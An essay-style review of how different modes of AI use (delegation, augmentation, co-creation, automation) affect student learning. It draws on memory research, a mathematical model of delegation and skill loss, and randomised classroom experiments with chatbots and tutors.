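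In the survey behind the scale, 1,500 US workers rated tasks from their own occupations in early 2025. H3 was the dominant preference in 45.2% of the 104 occupations. AI experts then judged which level was feasible for each task. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

How much human involvement a task needs is a poor guide to how much of it a learner should do. An agent in late 2026 could probably write the report on sleep and marks with almost no help, which would put the task at H1 or H2. But the course sets the report so that students practise statistics, and they need that practice however good the agent becomes.

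*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role they leave to the user.

| User's role | What the user does or can do | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and runs the work, calling on the agent for help | Augmentation |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Co-creation |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and asks for changes, but may be unable to edit the work or take over | Delegation |
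| Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Delegation |
| Observer | Reads a log of the agent's activity and can use an emergency off-switch | Delegation or automation |

These roles separate kinds of delegation that the four modes group together. A consultant has to form opinions during the work, whereas an approver can just click "yes", a problem the essay lists as unsolved. But the observer role does not distinguish a student who asks for one report from one who schedules a report every week.

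The essay mainly argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. A university could therefore give students a strong agent but restrict it so that students stay in the operator role, which the essay recommends for people building a skill. The essay also suggests that a collaborating agent could deliberately leave some tasks for the user to practice. It reports no trial of either idea.

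The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a scheme about teachers rather than learners. *A conceptual framework for teacher-AI teaming in education* (OECD, 2026), a chapter in its *Digital Education Outlook*, distinguishes AI that replaces, complements or augments a teacher's competence. Building on the last two, it proposes five levels of teamwork between teacher and AI: transactional, situational, operational, praxical and synergistic. Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025) present the same five levels, in response to concerns that automating teaching tasks could reduce teachers' agency and weaken their profession.

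The OECD's three labels describe what happens to a person's competence, while the four modes describe who does what. Researchers need to distinguish the two, because if an arrangement counts as augmentation only once someone has become more competent, then "augmentation builds competence" is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

Anthropic's three modes, which Dakan and Feller developed, add to the confusion over terms. They use "augmentation" to mean that humans and AI collaborate as thinking partners. This is close to co-creation, although a student could work with such a partner and still write every line alone. The table shows how much the meanings differ.

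| Word | Source | Meaning in that source | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Dakan and Feller | AI executes a specific task on a person's instruction | Delegation |
| Automation | Irons and colleagues | AI completes a whole task, including the decision | Automation or delegation |
| Agency | Dakan and Feller | A person configures AI to perform future tasks independently | Automation |
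| Augmentation | Dakan and Feller | Humans and AI collaborate as thinking partners | Co-creation, mostly |
| Augmentation | *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Anything from an equal partnership to continuous human involvement | Co-creation or augmentation |
| Augmentation | *A conceptual framework for teacher-AI teaming in education* | An effect of AI on a teacher's competence | None |
| Collaboration | Irons and colleagues | A sustained exchange that leads to a decision | Augmentation or co-creation |

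A finding that "augmentation" helps or harms skill therefore means little until the reader knows who did the work in that study.

### A survey that separates execution, collaboration and leadership

If a single scale from human to machine control were enough, people who think a task needs a lot of collaboration should want AI to do less of it. The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* can test this. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI before each saw one of five scenarios, chosen at random, in each of nine areas of life, including travel, health, work and learning. This gave 2,601 ratings in all. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want AI to do (execution), how much collaboration the task would need, and how far the AI should lead if they did it as a team.

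After adjusting for trust in the agent, expected savings, privacy concerns and other factors, the researchers found that each extra point for AI leadership was associated with 0.20 of a point more desired execution, on five-point scales. For collaboration, the increase was only 0.01 of a point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from −0.03 to 0.05. The results did not show the drop in desired execution that a single line predicts.

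Answers about learning show the same pattern. Respondents wanted more automation for learning than for any other area except travel and communication, and learning had the smallest share who wanted none (9.7%). But they also rated learning as needing slightly more collaboration than average (about 3.37 out of 5, against 3.24 overall). Those open to some automation described what they wanted in their own words. Of the usable answers, 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task or take an action, 66.2% included a request for help or suggestions, and about a quarter included both.

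The paper refers to "desired" collaboration, but the survey question was about how much was needed, and someone can think a task needs their involvement without wanting to give it. The respondents were also imagining these agents rather than using them. The paper adds a fourth dimension, authority, meaning whether important actions stay subject to human approval. This dimension came from the open answers, so there are no ratings to show how it relates to the other three.

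Even so, the result is good evidence against putting execution and human involvement on one scale. It is weaker evidence that leadership needs its own scale, since leadership and execution tended to rise together. The finding also matters for the Human Agency Scale, which uses almost the same question about collaboration. A worker's H level does not show how much of the task they want to hand over, though workers were asked about that separately.

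### Four hard cases

Autocomplete in a code editor suggests the rest of a line, or several lines, and the programmer presses a key to accept. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes it in the help an operator receives, which would make it augmentation. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale it is at level 5, because the computer inserts its suggestion if the human approves. But a student who accepts suggestions for 45 of a program's 60 lines has shared the authorship, and by that test the program is a co-creation. None of these labels shows whether the student already knew what to write, and so whether accepting the suggestion only saved typing or let the student skip the problem.

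A tutor that withholds answers is hard to classify for a different reason. The program chooses the exercise, marks the attempt and gives only hints, while the student works out the solution. This looks like augmentation because the student carries out the steps, but in augmentation the person is supposed to make the decisions. Here the program makes several of them, including whether the student may see the answer. Shneiderman's axes do not resolve the problem, since a tutor with low human control and high automation would be placed beside an automated grading system that requires nothing from the student. Considering the five parts of control separately describes the case better than any of these labels. The program's control is also limited, because a student who gets stuck can usually paste the exercise into another chatbot.

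Some students have an agent write a program and then study it, tracing what each function does and changing parts to see what breaks. They delegate the writing, but studying the code is a separate task, which they might do alone or with the AI answering questions. In the second case, the AI augments the studying. Calling the whole activity delegation would hide the studying and group these students with classmates who never opened the file. They practise reading and modifying code but get little practice at writing a program from scratch, so a test of only one of these skills could misrepresent what they learned.

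A session that drifts from one mode to another may be the hardest case to classify. Suppose the statistics student makes 20 requests in an evening. The first 12 ask what things mean, such as why anyone would sleep 99 hours. The next five ask for single lines of code, and the last three ask the AI to fit the model, interpret it and write the results. By number of requests, 60% of the session was augmentation, but most of it may have been delegation if judged by who wrote the report. The student may never have decided to hand over the report, because each request went only a little further than the one before. Researchers can partly solve this by classifying each request instead of the whole session, much as Son and colleagues did with the designers' 255 turns. They should also record the order of the requests, because a student who asks 12 questions and then hands over the work is left with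 less to do than one who hands it over first and then asks 12 questions about how the result came about.

### When to use the modes, and when to use dimensions

Control has five parts. If each part belongs to either the person or the system, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. If they can also share a part, there are 3⁵ = 243, more than any experiment could compare. The four modes cover a few common arrangements that a teacher can explain in a sentence and a researcher can assign at random, so they are useful for setting course rules and comparing groups. They work best when one arrangement lasts for the whole task.

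Separate dimensions are better for a tutor that controls the exercise while the learner does the thinking, and for any session that changes partway through. A researcher studying such cases should record who decided and who did the work at each step. The researcher should also record whether the learner made an attempt before the AI helped, and what the learner did with the result. None of the schemes above includes these last two, but they distinguish the two students using autocomplete from each other, and the student who studied the agent's code from the one who never opened it.

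## Why the mode should affect learning

Attempting a task before the AI helps should improve how well a learner remembers it, because people tend to remember what they produce better than what they read. Psychologists have studied this effect and three related ones since the 1970s, mostly with lists of words, simple movements and construction tasks for children. The four modes differ in how much of each effect they preserve.

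### Producing an answer instead of reading one

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 psychology students 100 cards with pairs of related words. Half read both words aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to produce "fast". The letter and the rule linking the words (here, synonyms) left so little choice that both groups said nearly the same words. On a recognition test straight afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. In a second experiment, the effect appeared whether or not people knew a test was coming.

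The third experiment is the most relevant to dividing up work. Producing a word helped people recognise that word later, but did not help them recognise the cue word printed beside it. If larger tasks work the same way, a student who writes the research question and leaves the analysis to an agent should remember the question better than the analysis. But when people had to recall words from a cue instead of recognising them, the benefit extended beyond the word they had produced.

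Learning word pairs is very different from learning statistics. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) report, though, that researchers had also found the effect with sentences, and after delays of up to ten days. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends it to arithmetic. Hirshman and Bjork also list some studies that failed to find it. In one, by Donaldson and Bass, the advantage disappeared when all participants, including those who only read the pairs, had to rate how closely the two words were related in meaning. So a student who examines an agent's work closely might lose less than one who skims it.

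### Useful difficulty, useful errors and temporary help

*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people practised three movement patterns, 18 times each. Each pattern meant knocking down three of six small barriers in a set order as fast as possible. One group finished practising each pattern before starting the next, and the other practised the patterns in random order. The first group improved faster during practice. Ten days later, on a test in random order, the random-order group did far better, and the first group seemed to have learned almost nothing. On a test of one pattern at a time, the two groups did about equally well.

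Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions like these, which slow people down during practice but help them remember and transfer what they learn. Bjork and Bjork explain them with two quantities. Storage strength is how well something is embedded in memory, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now. Practice adds most to storage strength when retrieval strength is low. A student who reads a command in a chatbot's reply and types it a second later is practising while retrieval strength is very high, so the practice should add little to storage strength.

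Difficulty helps only if the learner can eventually overcome it. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, stress that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it, so the best level of difficulty depends on what the learner already knows. The subject also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science* describes mixed results in science lessons, where spacing and mixing the material could improve retention but sometimes made it harder for students to work out the general principle.

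*Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (Kornell, Hays and Bjork, 2009) found that people learned more by guessing wrongly and then seeing the answer than by reading the question and answer together. Some experiments used questions people could not possibly answer, such as which peace treaty ended the fictional Calumet War. In others, people saw a word such as "whale" and guessed a loosely related one ("mammal"), and the researchers excluded the rare correct guesses. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) found the benefit when feedback immediately followed the failed attempt. A chatbot can give feedback within seconds at any hour, so in this respect a student who tries first and then asks may do better than one working alone.

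Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner manage a task they could not yet do alone. The idea goes back to Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six jobs for the tutor:

- interest the child in the task
- reduce the number of steps
- keep the child working towards the goal
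- point out how the child's attempt differs from the ideal solution
- limit frustration
- demonstrate how to do it

Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper was descriptive and based on observations of one tutor. It shows what good help can look like, but it did not test whether such help works better than other kinds.

The help also has to end. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that supplies paragraph structures for most of an essay but none for the last few paragraphs. They add that judging when to withdraw support is hard for both teachers and AI systems. A general-purpose chatbot makes this harder, because it adapts its help to the student's requests and the student can always ask for more.

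| Process | Automation | Delegation | Augmentation | Co-creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing answers | Only at set-up | Only the request and the verdict | Kept, if the student tries before asking | Kept for the parts the student does |
| Useful difficulty | Removed after set-up | Remains in checking the result | Kept, though each hint reduces it | Kept if the student takes on hard parts |
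| Learning from one's own errors | Removed after set-up | Mostly replaced by spotting the AI's errors | Kept, with fast feedback | Kept for the parts the student does |
| Help that fades | Absent | Absent | Possible, if hints become rarer | Possible, if the student's share grows |

In the sleep survey, a student who includes the 99s in the average and gets 11.6 hours has made an error worth learning from. If an agent does the analysis and drops the 99s, the student doesn't make that error or learn from it.

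### Effects with a technology and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are what people achieve while working in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes in what they can do later without it. The distinction fits AI well, although the paper was about the computers of its day. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who plays more rhythmically while a metronome is ticking, which is an effect with the metronome. An effect of the metronome would be a better sense of rhythm once it is switched off.

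The difference between performance and learning also applies to someone practising without a tool, whereas this distinction is about what a tool adds during use and what effects remain afterwards. Both effects can be good. A metronome can improve a pianist's playing today and their sense of rhythm, so a large boost from AI does not by itself imply a loss of skill. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on "mindful engagement" in the partnership with the tool, so a pianist who ignores the metronome may get neither benefit.

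They also asked whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. If it belongs to the pair, lasting effects matter less, at least while the machine is available. Perkins (1993) concentrated on effects with technology for a similar reason, treating thinking as spread across people, symbols and tools. That is a sensible way to judge an engineer who will always have the software. It suits a student less well, because people who use an agent still have to judge its work themselves.

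### When handing work over should help

The effects described so far mostly count against handing work to AI. One argument for it is that attention is limited. A student struggling with the syntax of a plotting command is probably not thinking about whether the plot answers the question. Woollaston and colleagues accept that giving routine work to a tool can free attention for harder reasoning, but warn that this often turns into "cognitive surrender", in which the AI does the harder reasoning too.

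Suppose a two-hour assignment consists of 90 minutes of coding and 30 minutes of interpretation. If an agent writes the code, the student could spend all two hours on interpretation and get four times as much practice at it, or could interpret for 30 minutes and stop. Offloading the coding frees up time, but what the student learns depends on how they use it.

Research on worked examples makes a stronger case for help. A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. The psychologist John Sweller and others have argued since the 1980s that beginners often learn more from studying such examples than from solving the same problems unaided. A beginner without a method must search for one, which uses up the attention needed to notice why the right steps work. The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain knowledge, and can reverse, because someone who already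 knows a method gains little from reading it again.

This conflicts less with the generation effect than it seems to. Bjork and Bjork wrote in 2011 that by looking up an answer "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity", but they meant answers the learner could have worked out from what they already knew. A student who has never heard of regression cannot work one out. Demonstrating the task is also one of the tutor's six jobs in scaffolding, so even the research that favours effort includes showing people how to do things.

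Each side's prediction should therefore hold at a different point in a course. In the first week, the statistics student might learn most by studying an analysis that the AI has produced with every step explained. By the fourth week, when the student can do part of an analysis alone, the student should learn more by trying first and asking the AI afterwards. The AI can format the graphs all term without much harm to learning, unless the course teaches graphing.

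An agent's finished report can serve as a worked example only if the student studies it instead of handing it in, and even then it may contain the code and the result without the reasons for choosing that method. A beginner who delegates the work and then studies the report can learn more than from an evening of failed attempts, but will probably learn very little from delegating alone.

Learners may not notice which way of working helps them learn. Bjork and Bjork's 2011 chapter describes a study by Simon and Bjork in which people learned three keystroke patterns and predicted their scores for the next day. Those who had practised the patterns in mixed order predicted quite accurately, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were far too confident. Students who choose how to use AI by how well the work is going could likewise overestimate how much they are learning.

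### How small differences in delegation could grow

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of what happens when people keep making that choice. A learner faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest. Two quantities change over time. Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how well the learner works alone. The delegated share, p, also runs from 0 to 1. The AI has a fixed skill, a. In simpler letters than the paper's, the two rules are:

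change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

change in p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first rule, (1 − p)(1 − s) is learning from practice, which is larger when the learner does more tasks alone and has more left to learn. The term d·p·s is skill that fades through disuse, and d sets how strong that effect is. In the second rule, (1 − s)² is the average loss on the learner's own work, where 0 is perfect, and (1 − a)² is the average loss on the AI's work. If the AI's loss is smaller, the learner delegates more next time, and k sets how quickly. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

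When learners delegate more, they practice less, which lowers their skill. The AI then looks better by comparison, so they delegate even more. This loop can also run the other way, with more practice leading to less delegation.

Take two learners, Ana and Ben, who both start with a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. Ana delegates 30% of tasks and Ben 40%. The values d = 2, k = 3 and a = 0.5 are the defaults that Huang and Vishnoi use for their graphs, and nobody estimated them from real learners. In the first round, the changes in skill are:

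Ana: 0.25 × (0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5) = +0.0125

Ben: 0.25 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5) = −0.025

Ana is now slightly better than the AI and will delegate less, while Ben is slightly worse and will delegate more. Applying the two rules repeatedly gives the illustrative numbers in the following table.

| Round | Ana's skill | Ana's delegated share | Ben's skill | Ben's delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
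| Start | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 29% | 0.46 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 26% | 0.42 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 21% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 14% | 0.24 | 90% |

Ana is heading for full skill and no delegation, and Ben for no skill and full delegation, which are the model's two stable outcomes. Between them is a balance point where neither quantity changes, in this example at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third, but any small push away from it tends to grow. A boundary through that point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. The boundary rises with skill, so a skilled learner can delegate more before crossing it, while a beginner can cross it by delegating fairly little.

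The learners split because they adjust how much they delegate. If Ana and Ben had kept their shares fixed at 30% and 40%, their skills would have settled at about 0.54 and 0.43.

After eight rounds, Ben's average loss on the tasks he does alone has risen from 0.25 to 0.58. A teacher who saw only the work he submits would hardly notice this decline, because the AI does 90% of that work and its average loss has risen only from 0.25 to 0.28.

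A more capable AI lowers the boundary. If the AI's skill were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the balance point would fall to a delegated share of 25%, and Ana, starting at 30%, would end up like Ben. Making delegation less attractive raises the boundary. If Ben counted an extra loss of 0.11 for each delegated task, perhaps because he valued the practice, he would delegate as if the AI's skill were only 0.4. He would then start on the safe side of the boundary and recover.

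Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out weaker than the AI will eventually do worse with adaptive delegation than without AI, however good the early results are. Any early advantage ends by the time the learner would have overtaken the AI by practising alone.

### What the model assumes

That proof depends on the assumption that anyone who practises alone will approach perfect skill, and so will overtake any imperfect AI. This is hard to believe for tasks on which AI already outperforms most experts. A learner who would never catch up with the AI might lose skill by delegating and still always get better results than by working alone.

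The model's account of forgetting is also severe, because in the main version a learner who delegates everything loses all their skill. Bjork and Bjork (2020) argue that unused memories remain stored but become harder to reach, rather than fading away. Their theory also implies that people relearn well-learned skills faster. An experienced programmer in Ben's position might therefore recover with a few weeks of practice, while a beginner would have much less to recover. The factor s(1 − s) makes it even harder to escape low skill in the model, because it slows improvement when skill is close to zero, whereas beginners often improve quickly. Huang and Vishnoi describe this factor as a modelling choice, not a claim about how people learn.

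The learners in the model also care only about results, so they never choose to practise in order to learn unless someone adds a penalty like Ben's. Every task is either delegated or done alone, so the model leaves out augmentation and co-creation, in which a learner could use AI on every task and still practise.

One variant of the model lets people learn from the AI's output, which makes it closer to delegation followed by study. The low-skill outcome remains, but at a higher level of skill. If learning from the output is as strong as the loss through disuse, and the AI's skill is 0.5, someone who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.25 instead of 0. If the AI's skill is 0.9 and learning is three times as strong as the loss, they settle at about 0.68. These values are also illustrative, but they show that the low-skill outcome need not be very low for someone who studies a good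 AI's output.

Another variant makes the AI's output depend on the user's skill. For example, a better writer gives clearer instructions and makes better revisions. Delegated work then has a skill of w·s + (1 − w)·a, where s is the user's skill, a is the AI's, and w is the weight given to the user's. With w = 0.5, a learner at 0.2 using an AI at 0.5 produces delegated work with a skill of 0.35. The difference in loss that draws this learner towards delegation shrinks from 0.39 to about 0.22, so beginners have less reason to delegate, and the boundary moves up for them. For skilled users it can move down, because they get more out of the AI and have less reason to stop relying on it. In simulations, the two stable outcomes remained. If output depended entirely on the user (w = 1), the AI would offer no advantage, the delegated share would never change and the split would disappear.

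No human data support the model yet, and Huang and Vishnoi use made-up data to demonstrate how to fit it. They say it would count against the model if a learner's starting position relative to the fitted boundary failed to predict their later unassisted performance, if early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who started at the same level, or if a more capable AI did not lower the boundary.

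### When delegation might preserve learning

Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, propose a theory of learning that allows a good deal of delegation. They argue that delegation can preserve learning when the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable reasoning or evidence. They think it undermines learning when these jobs gradually pass to the AI and the learner mostly accepts its fluent answers.

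After framing and judging, the learner must also check the AI's output and then rework it into something they could explain, adapt or reproduce with less help. Yan and Gašević call this reworking "reconstructive internalization". For the statistics student, it might mean explaining why the agent chose a regression, saying when that choice would be wrong and repeating the analysis on another file. The student has learned only if they can still do such things later with less support.

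The theory fits the research on worked examples, since studying a solution plays a large role in both. It fits less easily with Slamecka and Graf's third experiment, in which producing material improved recognition only of what people had produced. On that evidence, a student who frames the question and judges the report should get better at framing and judging, but not necessarily at choosing a method. Reconstruction could help with choosing a method too, but a student who reconstructs the whole analysis does much of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

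Yan and Gašević derive six propositions that researchers could test. Each implies a result that would count against the theory.

| Proposition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Learners gain more when they keep framing the problem, setting criteria and justifying answers | Learners who receive direct answers do just as well later without AI |
| Having to verify or justify AI output improves later transfer | The requirement slows people down but makes no difference on a delayed test |
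| People who substantially rework AI output understand more later | People who lightly edit it understand just as much |
| With little checking or reworking, assisted results say little about later unassisted results | The two are closely related even then |
| What learners do during the work predicts learning better than the quality of the product | The finished product predicts it equally well |
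| Repeated easy delegation without reworking makes people more dependent and worse at judging their own ability | Neither changes over time |

A fair test of the third proposition would assign some students at random to rework the output and others to edit it lightly.

The theory could also become impossible to refute if researchers used the final test to decide who had really reconstructed the answer, because any student who failed could be counted as not having done so. Researchers would have to measure reconstruction while students worked, for example from their revisions and explanations, before seeing the test scores. Yan and Gašević acknowledge that measuring these processes is an open problem. They also describe their prediction about repeated delegation as more plausible than established, since most studies so far have been short.

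## Experiments that assign learners to a mode

In a few randomised experiments, researchers have decided how learners could use AI instead of letting them choose. These experiments give the best evidence that the mode itself matters. Most compare an AI that will do the work with one that only helps, so they test delegation against augmentation. However, learners with either tool still decide how much of the work to do themselves.

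### An agent against a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students at two US colleges built a web version of "zic-zac-zoe", a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half of them, chosen at random, could delegate to an agent that edited their files directly, and they could accept, reject or rewrite its changes. The other half got a chatbot for augmentation, which could not see their code and gave only syntax help and generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

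The students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them that a test would follow. The agent group met more of the requirements and finished sooner. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing none of it except any snippet included in a question. The chatbot group scored more than 0.80 standard deviations higher on this test, but the gap varied greatly with the kind of question.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | Effect size (d) |
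|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would give 50% on the second kind of question, so the agent group could barely recognise its own code. The two groups did equally well on the last kind. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves even if they do not learn the code.

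Part of the recall gap may be due to program length. The agent group's main program files averaged 125 lines and the chatbot group's 83, so the agent group had more to remember. Length does not explain the gap on questions about what a snippet was for, since the students had the snippet in front of them. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, wrote the questions from each student's code and could have written harder ones for one group, but the researchers checked samples by hand and found no such difference.

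Understanding should matter most when someone has to change a program. The students next had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and add a reset button, and this time both groups had only the restricted chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so there was no clear difference.

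The researchers attribute this near-tie to two effects that cancel out. By their estimates, starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, and understanding that code less well lowered it by about 20. Neither effect explains another 6 or 7 points in the agent group's favour, which could easily be chance. When they compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, the result reversed and the chatbot group extended its code better. The estimates above imply that its lead was roughly 14 points.

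This reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension gap, because the researchers did not assign students' initial accuracy. Novices using the agent produced first versions as accurate as those of experts, whereas among chatbot users the better programmers did better. A chatbot user who matched an agent user on the first task was therefore probably the stronger programmer, and might have extended the code better after any kind of help. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, but this probably accounts for only part of the difference in skill.

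Students still preferred the agent. Even those in the chatbot group rated their wish to use an agent for new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, against 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. Agent users reported a weaker understanding of their code than chatbot users did, so they were at least partly aware of the drawback. One agent user rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". One participant asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build it?

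The experiment had no group without AI, partly because the researchers doubted that they could stop students from using ChatGPT. Students in the augmentation group understood their code better than those in the delegation group, but either group might have done worse than students working without AI. The questions also covered one program the students had just finished, so they measured understanding of that program rather than a lasting skill.

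### Adding a group without AI

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) makes the missing comparison on a smaller scale. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one short Java problem alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The chatbot, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B, could write the whole solution or explain things, so participants could delegate, ask for help or mix the two. The researchers then planted faults in the code and asked participants to find them. Because everyone worked in all three ways, differences in ability between people could not produce the result.

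| | Code written alone | Code made with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

People understood code they had made with the chatbot less well than code they wrote alone, but much better than code they had never seen. The difference in time per fault between code made with the chatbot and code written alone was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time).

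On average, participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot. After using the chatbot, they took 30 seconds longer to look for faults and missed a few more. A working developer might gladly accept that trade on a program this small. Someone learning Java loses about ten minutes of practice, and the experiment did not test what they would have learned in that time. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One of them stopped as soon as the tests passed and called this "a problem for my future self".

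A related comparison suggests that such gaps last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without it. The AI group scored 89% on the coding tasks, and the other group scored 69%. But on a quiz about the work right afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. The group without AI was still ahead 48 hours later. Immediately after the session, 85% of that group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of the AI group.

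### A plain chatbot against a tutor

The best-known experiment that assigned learners to different kinds of help took place in high school mathematics classes in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) compared three groups drawn from nearly 1,000 pupils. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards and input from teachers, and gave pupils hints instead of answers. Both tools used GPT-4. The control group had only the usual resources, such as the textbook. After the practice period, all three groups sat an exam without AI.

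| Group | Practice problems, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No detectable difference |

The 17% is a share of the control group's score, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the results to standard deviations and get −0.19 SD for GPT Base and −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor. The GPT Base effect is small by convention, equal to about 5 marks out of 100, but it is still a bad result for a tool that pupils had used to practise the same subject.

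Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot, GPT Base, as a "crutch" during practice. That fits delegation, in which pupils hand over the problem and so practise little beyond asking. But pupils didn't have to delegate, since they could also have asked GPT Base to explain a method. The experiment therefore measured the average effect of making delegation easy, across pupils who delegated a lot and pupils who hardly did.

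GPT Tutor is a case of augmentation, since the pupils still had to solve the problems. They did more than twice as well during practice but no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. People often cite this result as a success, and in one sense it was. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus AI tutor, cautions that the safeguards reduced a harm rather than producing a gain. Fan adds that failing to detect a deficit in the tutor group does not prove there was none.

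The two AI groups also differed in more than one way. GPT Tutor withheld answers and gave hints that teachers had designed. Pupils who received full answers might also have avoided the loss if teachers had put the same effort into explanations to accompany them. The experiment shows that the safeguards together helped, by about 0.18 SD compared with GPT Base, but it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

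### Other ways of steering learners

Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same kind of AI. In four of them, including Bastani and colleagues', steering learners towards augmentation raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. These results are encouraging, but the gains are relative to another AI group, so a steered group can score higher just by avoiding a loss of learning that the other group suffers.

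Five experiments also had a group without AI, which allows a stricter comparison. Four are from Contractor and Reyes's list of six, and the fifth, by Fischer and colleagues, varied when the AI became available. The table shows how far each AI group scored above or below the group without AI on an unassisted test, in standard deviations (SD).

| Experiment | AI | What the researchers changed | Freer use | Steered use |
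|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | GPT-4 | Hints replaced answers | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Bassner and colleagues, Java programming | ChatGPT or Iris, a tutor | The tutor advised without revealing the solution | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | A generative AI assistant | Students followed a structured series of prompts | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | ChatGPT | Students got brief written advice on using AI to learn | 0.04 | −0.12 |
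| Fischer and colleagues, economics | A tutor based on GPT-4 | Students read for ten minutes before the AI became available | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Steered use led to more learning in two experiments and less in three, though several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Restricting an AI does not guarantee more learning.

Bassner and colleagues' result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the claim that tutors beat plain chatbots, since their design is the closest to that of the Turkish experiment. Both AI groups did better on the programming exercise than students without AI, and *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a proposal for designing programming courses, reports that they were also less frustrated. Yet neither group learned more than the control group. The plain chatbot did not harm learning here, so the tutor had nothing to prevent. The exercise lasted only 90 minutes,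 which may be too short for the way students work to make much difference. The researchers also analysed only 275 of the 452 students they had randomised, and losing that many can make the groups less comparable.

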